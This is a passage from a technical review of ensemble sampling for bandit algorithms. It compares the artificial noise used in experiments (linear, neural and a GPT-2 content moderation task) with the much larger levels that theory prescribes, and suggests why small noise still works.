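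The neural tests included a quadratic bandit with 100 features and 50 arms per round, drawn from 1,000 candidates. Li, Xu and colleagues compared Ensemble++ with a greedy network, Ensemble+ (an ordinary ensemble that adds a fixed random network to each member) and EpiNet, which feeds a random input into part of a network to vary its predictions. All networks had the same basic structure. Ensemble++ learned quickly, while the regret of the others kept growing linearly. It performed nearly as well when trained on a buffer much smaller than the full history of 100,000 rounds. The distribution of the artificial noise made little difference in the neural tests, although it matters a lot in the proofs.

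The largest test was a content moderation task that used about 135,000 social media posts and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The algorithm could publish or block each post. Publishing earned a reward of 1 if the post was harmless and −0.5 if it was hate speech, while blocking always earned 0.5. Publishing is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the post is harmless is above two thirds.

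This test requires exploration, because blocking a post earns the same reward whatever it contains, so the algorithm learns nothing about the post. A greedy algorithm that wrongly blocks a certain kind of post may never correct the mistake. Ensemble++ clearly outperformed the greedy version and did 5% better than Ensemble+. Training GPT-2 along with the rest of the model worked better than leaving it unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues also say that Ensemble++ reduced human reviews by about 80%, but they give no data to support this, and the algorithm in the experiment could not request a review.

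The two recent groups each report that their own method is best, but neither tested the other's. All the Neural-ES results come from the group that proposed it.

### Noise far below the theoretical level

The linear experiment of Sun and colleagues shows how far practice is from the theorems. It has 50 arms, 20 features, 10,000 rounds and reward noise of 0.5. With $\lambda=S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the noise that Lee and Oh's theorem prescribes has a standard deviation of

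$$\beta_T=0.5\sqrt{20\log\Big(1+\frac{10{,}000}{20}\Big)+2\log 20}+1\approx6.7.$$

Sun and colleagues used 0.1, which is 67 times smaller. The gap is even larger for Neural-ES. In the earlier example with one hidden layer and an effective dimension of about 34, the theorem's formula gives about 12 when $\lambda=S=\rho=1$.

| Setting | Reward noise | Artificial noise | Ratio | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
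| Lee and Oh's theorem | 0.5 | 6.7 | 13 | 147,000 |
| Lu and Van Roy, single neuron | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 or 50 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Sun and colleagues, linear | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25 |

The theoretical noise would be too large to be useful in an experiment of this length. If the algorithm spread all 10,000 pulls evenly over the 20 directions, each arm's uncertainty would fall to about 0.045. The noise in its estimate would still have a standard deviation of 0.30, while the arms' true means differ by only about 0.22 if $\theta^*$ has length 1. The ensemble would therefore still choose largely at random at the end. With noise of 0.1, the standard deviation would be 0.0045 instead of 0.30.

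The noise in the experiments is so small that the worst-case guarantee is meaningless, so the proofs of optimism cannot explain the good results. To offset the largest underestimate that the confidence bound allows, a member's noise would have to be 67 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability below $10^{-900}$.

### Why small noise can work

One likely reason is that confidence radii are much larger than typical errors. Here the radius is 6.7, but if the data were collected without regard to the rewards, the error for a fixed arm would typically be about 0.5 times its uncertainty.

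For this typical error, we estimate that all ten members of an ensemble underestimate the best arm's mean with a probability of about 38% when the noise is 0.1, 9% when it is 0.5 and 0.1% when it is 6.7. Noise of 0.1 therefore often leaves the ensemble without an optimistic member, even for typical errors. But the algorithm may not need one, because the best arm only has to look better than the other arms. If their means are clearly lower, it can do so even when its own estimate is too low. And if the second-best arm is nearly as good, choosing it instead loses little reward.

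Initial exploration could be another reason, but it cannot explain the linear results, because the linear ensemble had no warm-up. GLM-ES began with 500 warm-up rounds, or ten pulls per arm on average, which may have helped. Neural-ES pulled each arm only once. On the quadratic bandit, one reward per arm with noise of 0.5 is of very little use for telling apart arms whose means differ by about 0.06. Random initial weights may have helped in the tests of Lu and Van Roy, but they could not have helped here, since all members of Neural-ES start from the same weights.

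The test problems may also be easy. Random arm features rule out the traps in Hamidi and Bayati's examples, and each pull provides information about many other arms. A greedy algorithm might do well on such problems, but instead of a purely greedy baseline, Sun and colleagues include epsilon-greedy, which gives up reward to explore whether or not exploring is useful. The settings that Jia and colleagues tried for NPR include noise of 0.0001, which is practically greedy, but they do not report which setting performed best.

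The best evidence that artificial noise matters comes from tests that remove or nearly remove it. On the logistic bandit, very small noise led to rapidly growing regret, so that problem does require exploration. The results for greedy networks in the tests of Ensemble++ also suggest that noise matters. Too much noise also hurt performance on the logistic bandit, which supports the view that the theoretical radius is too cautious for ordinary problems. The tests of ensemble size don't show how the amount of noise affects regret, because they kept the noise at 0.1 throughout.

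None of these experiments includes a problem designed to make small noise fail. A direct test would be to run the same ensemble with noise of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 6.7, both on random arms and on the examples of Hamidi and Bayati. If small noise did well only on the random arms, its success would be due mainly to the easy test problems.

The experiments also do not measure how often the chosen model is optimistic. They measure only regret, reward, accuracy and computation. Low regret does not show that the model is optimistic, since an algorithm that underestimates every arm can still rank them correctly. The true means are known in a simulation, so checking would take only one comparison per round.
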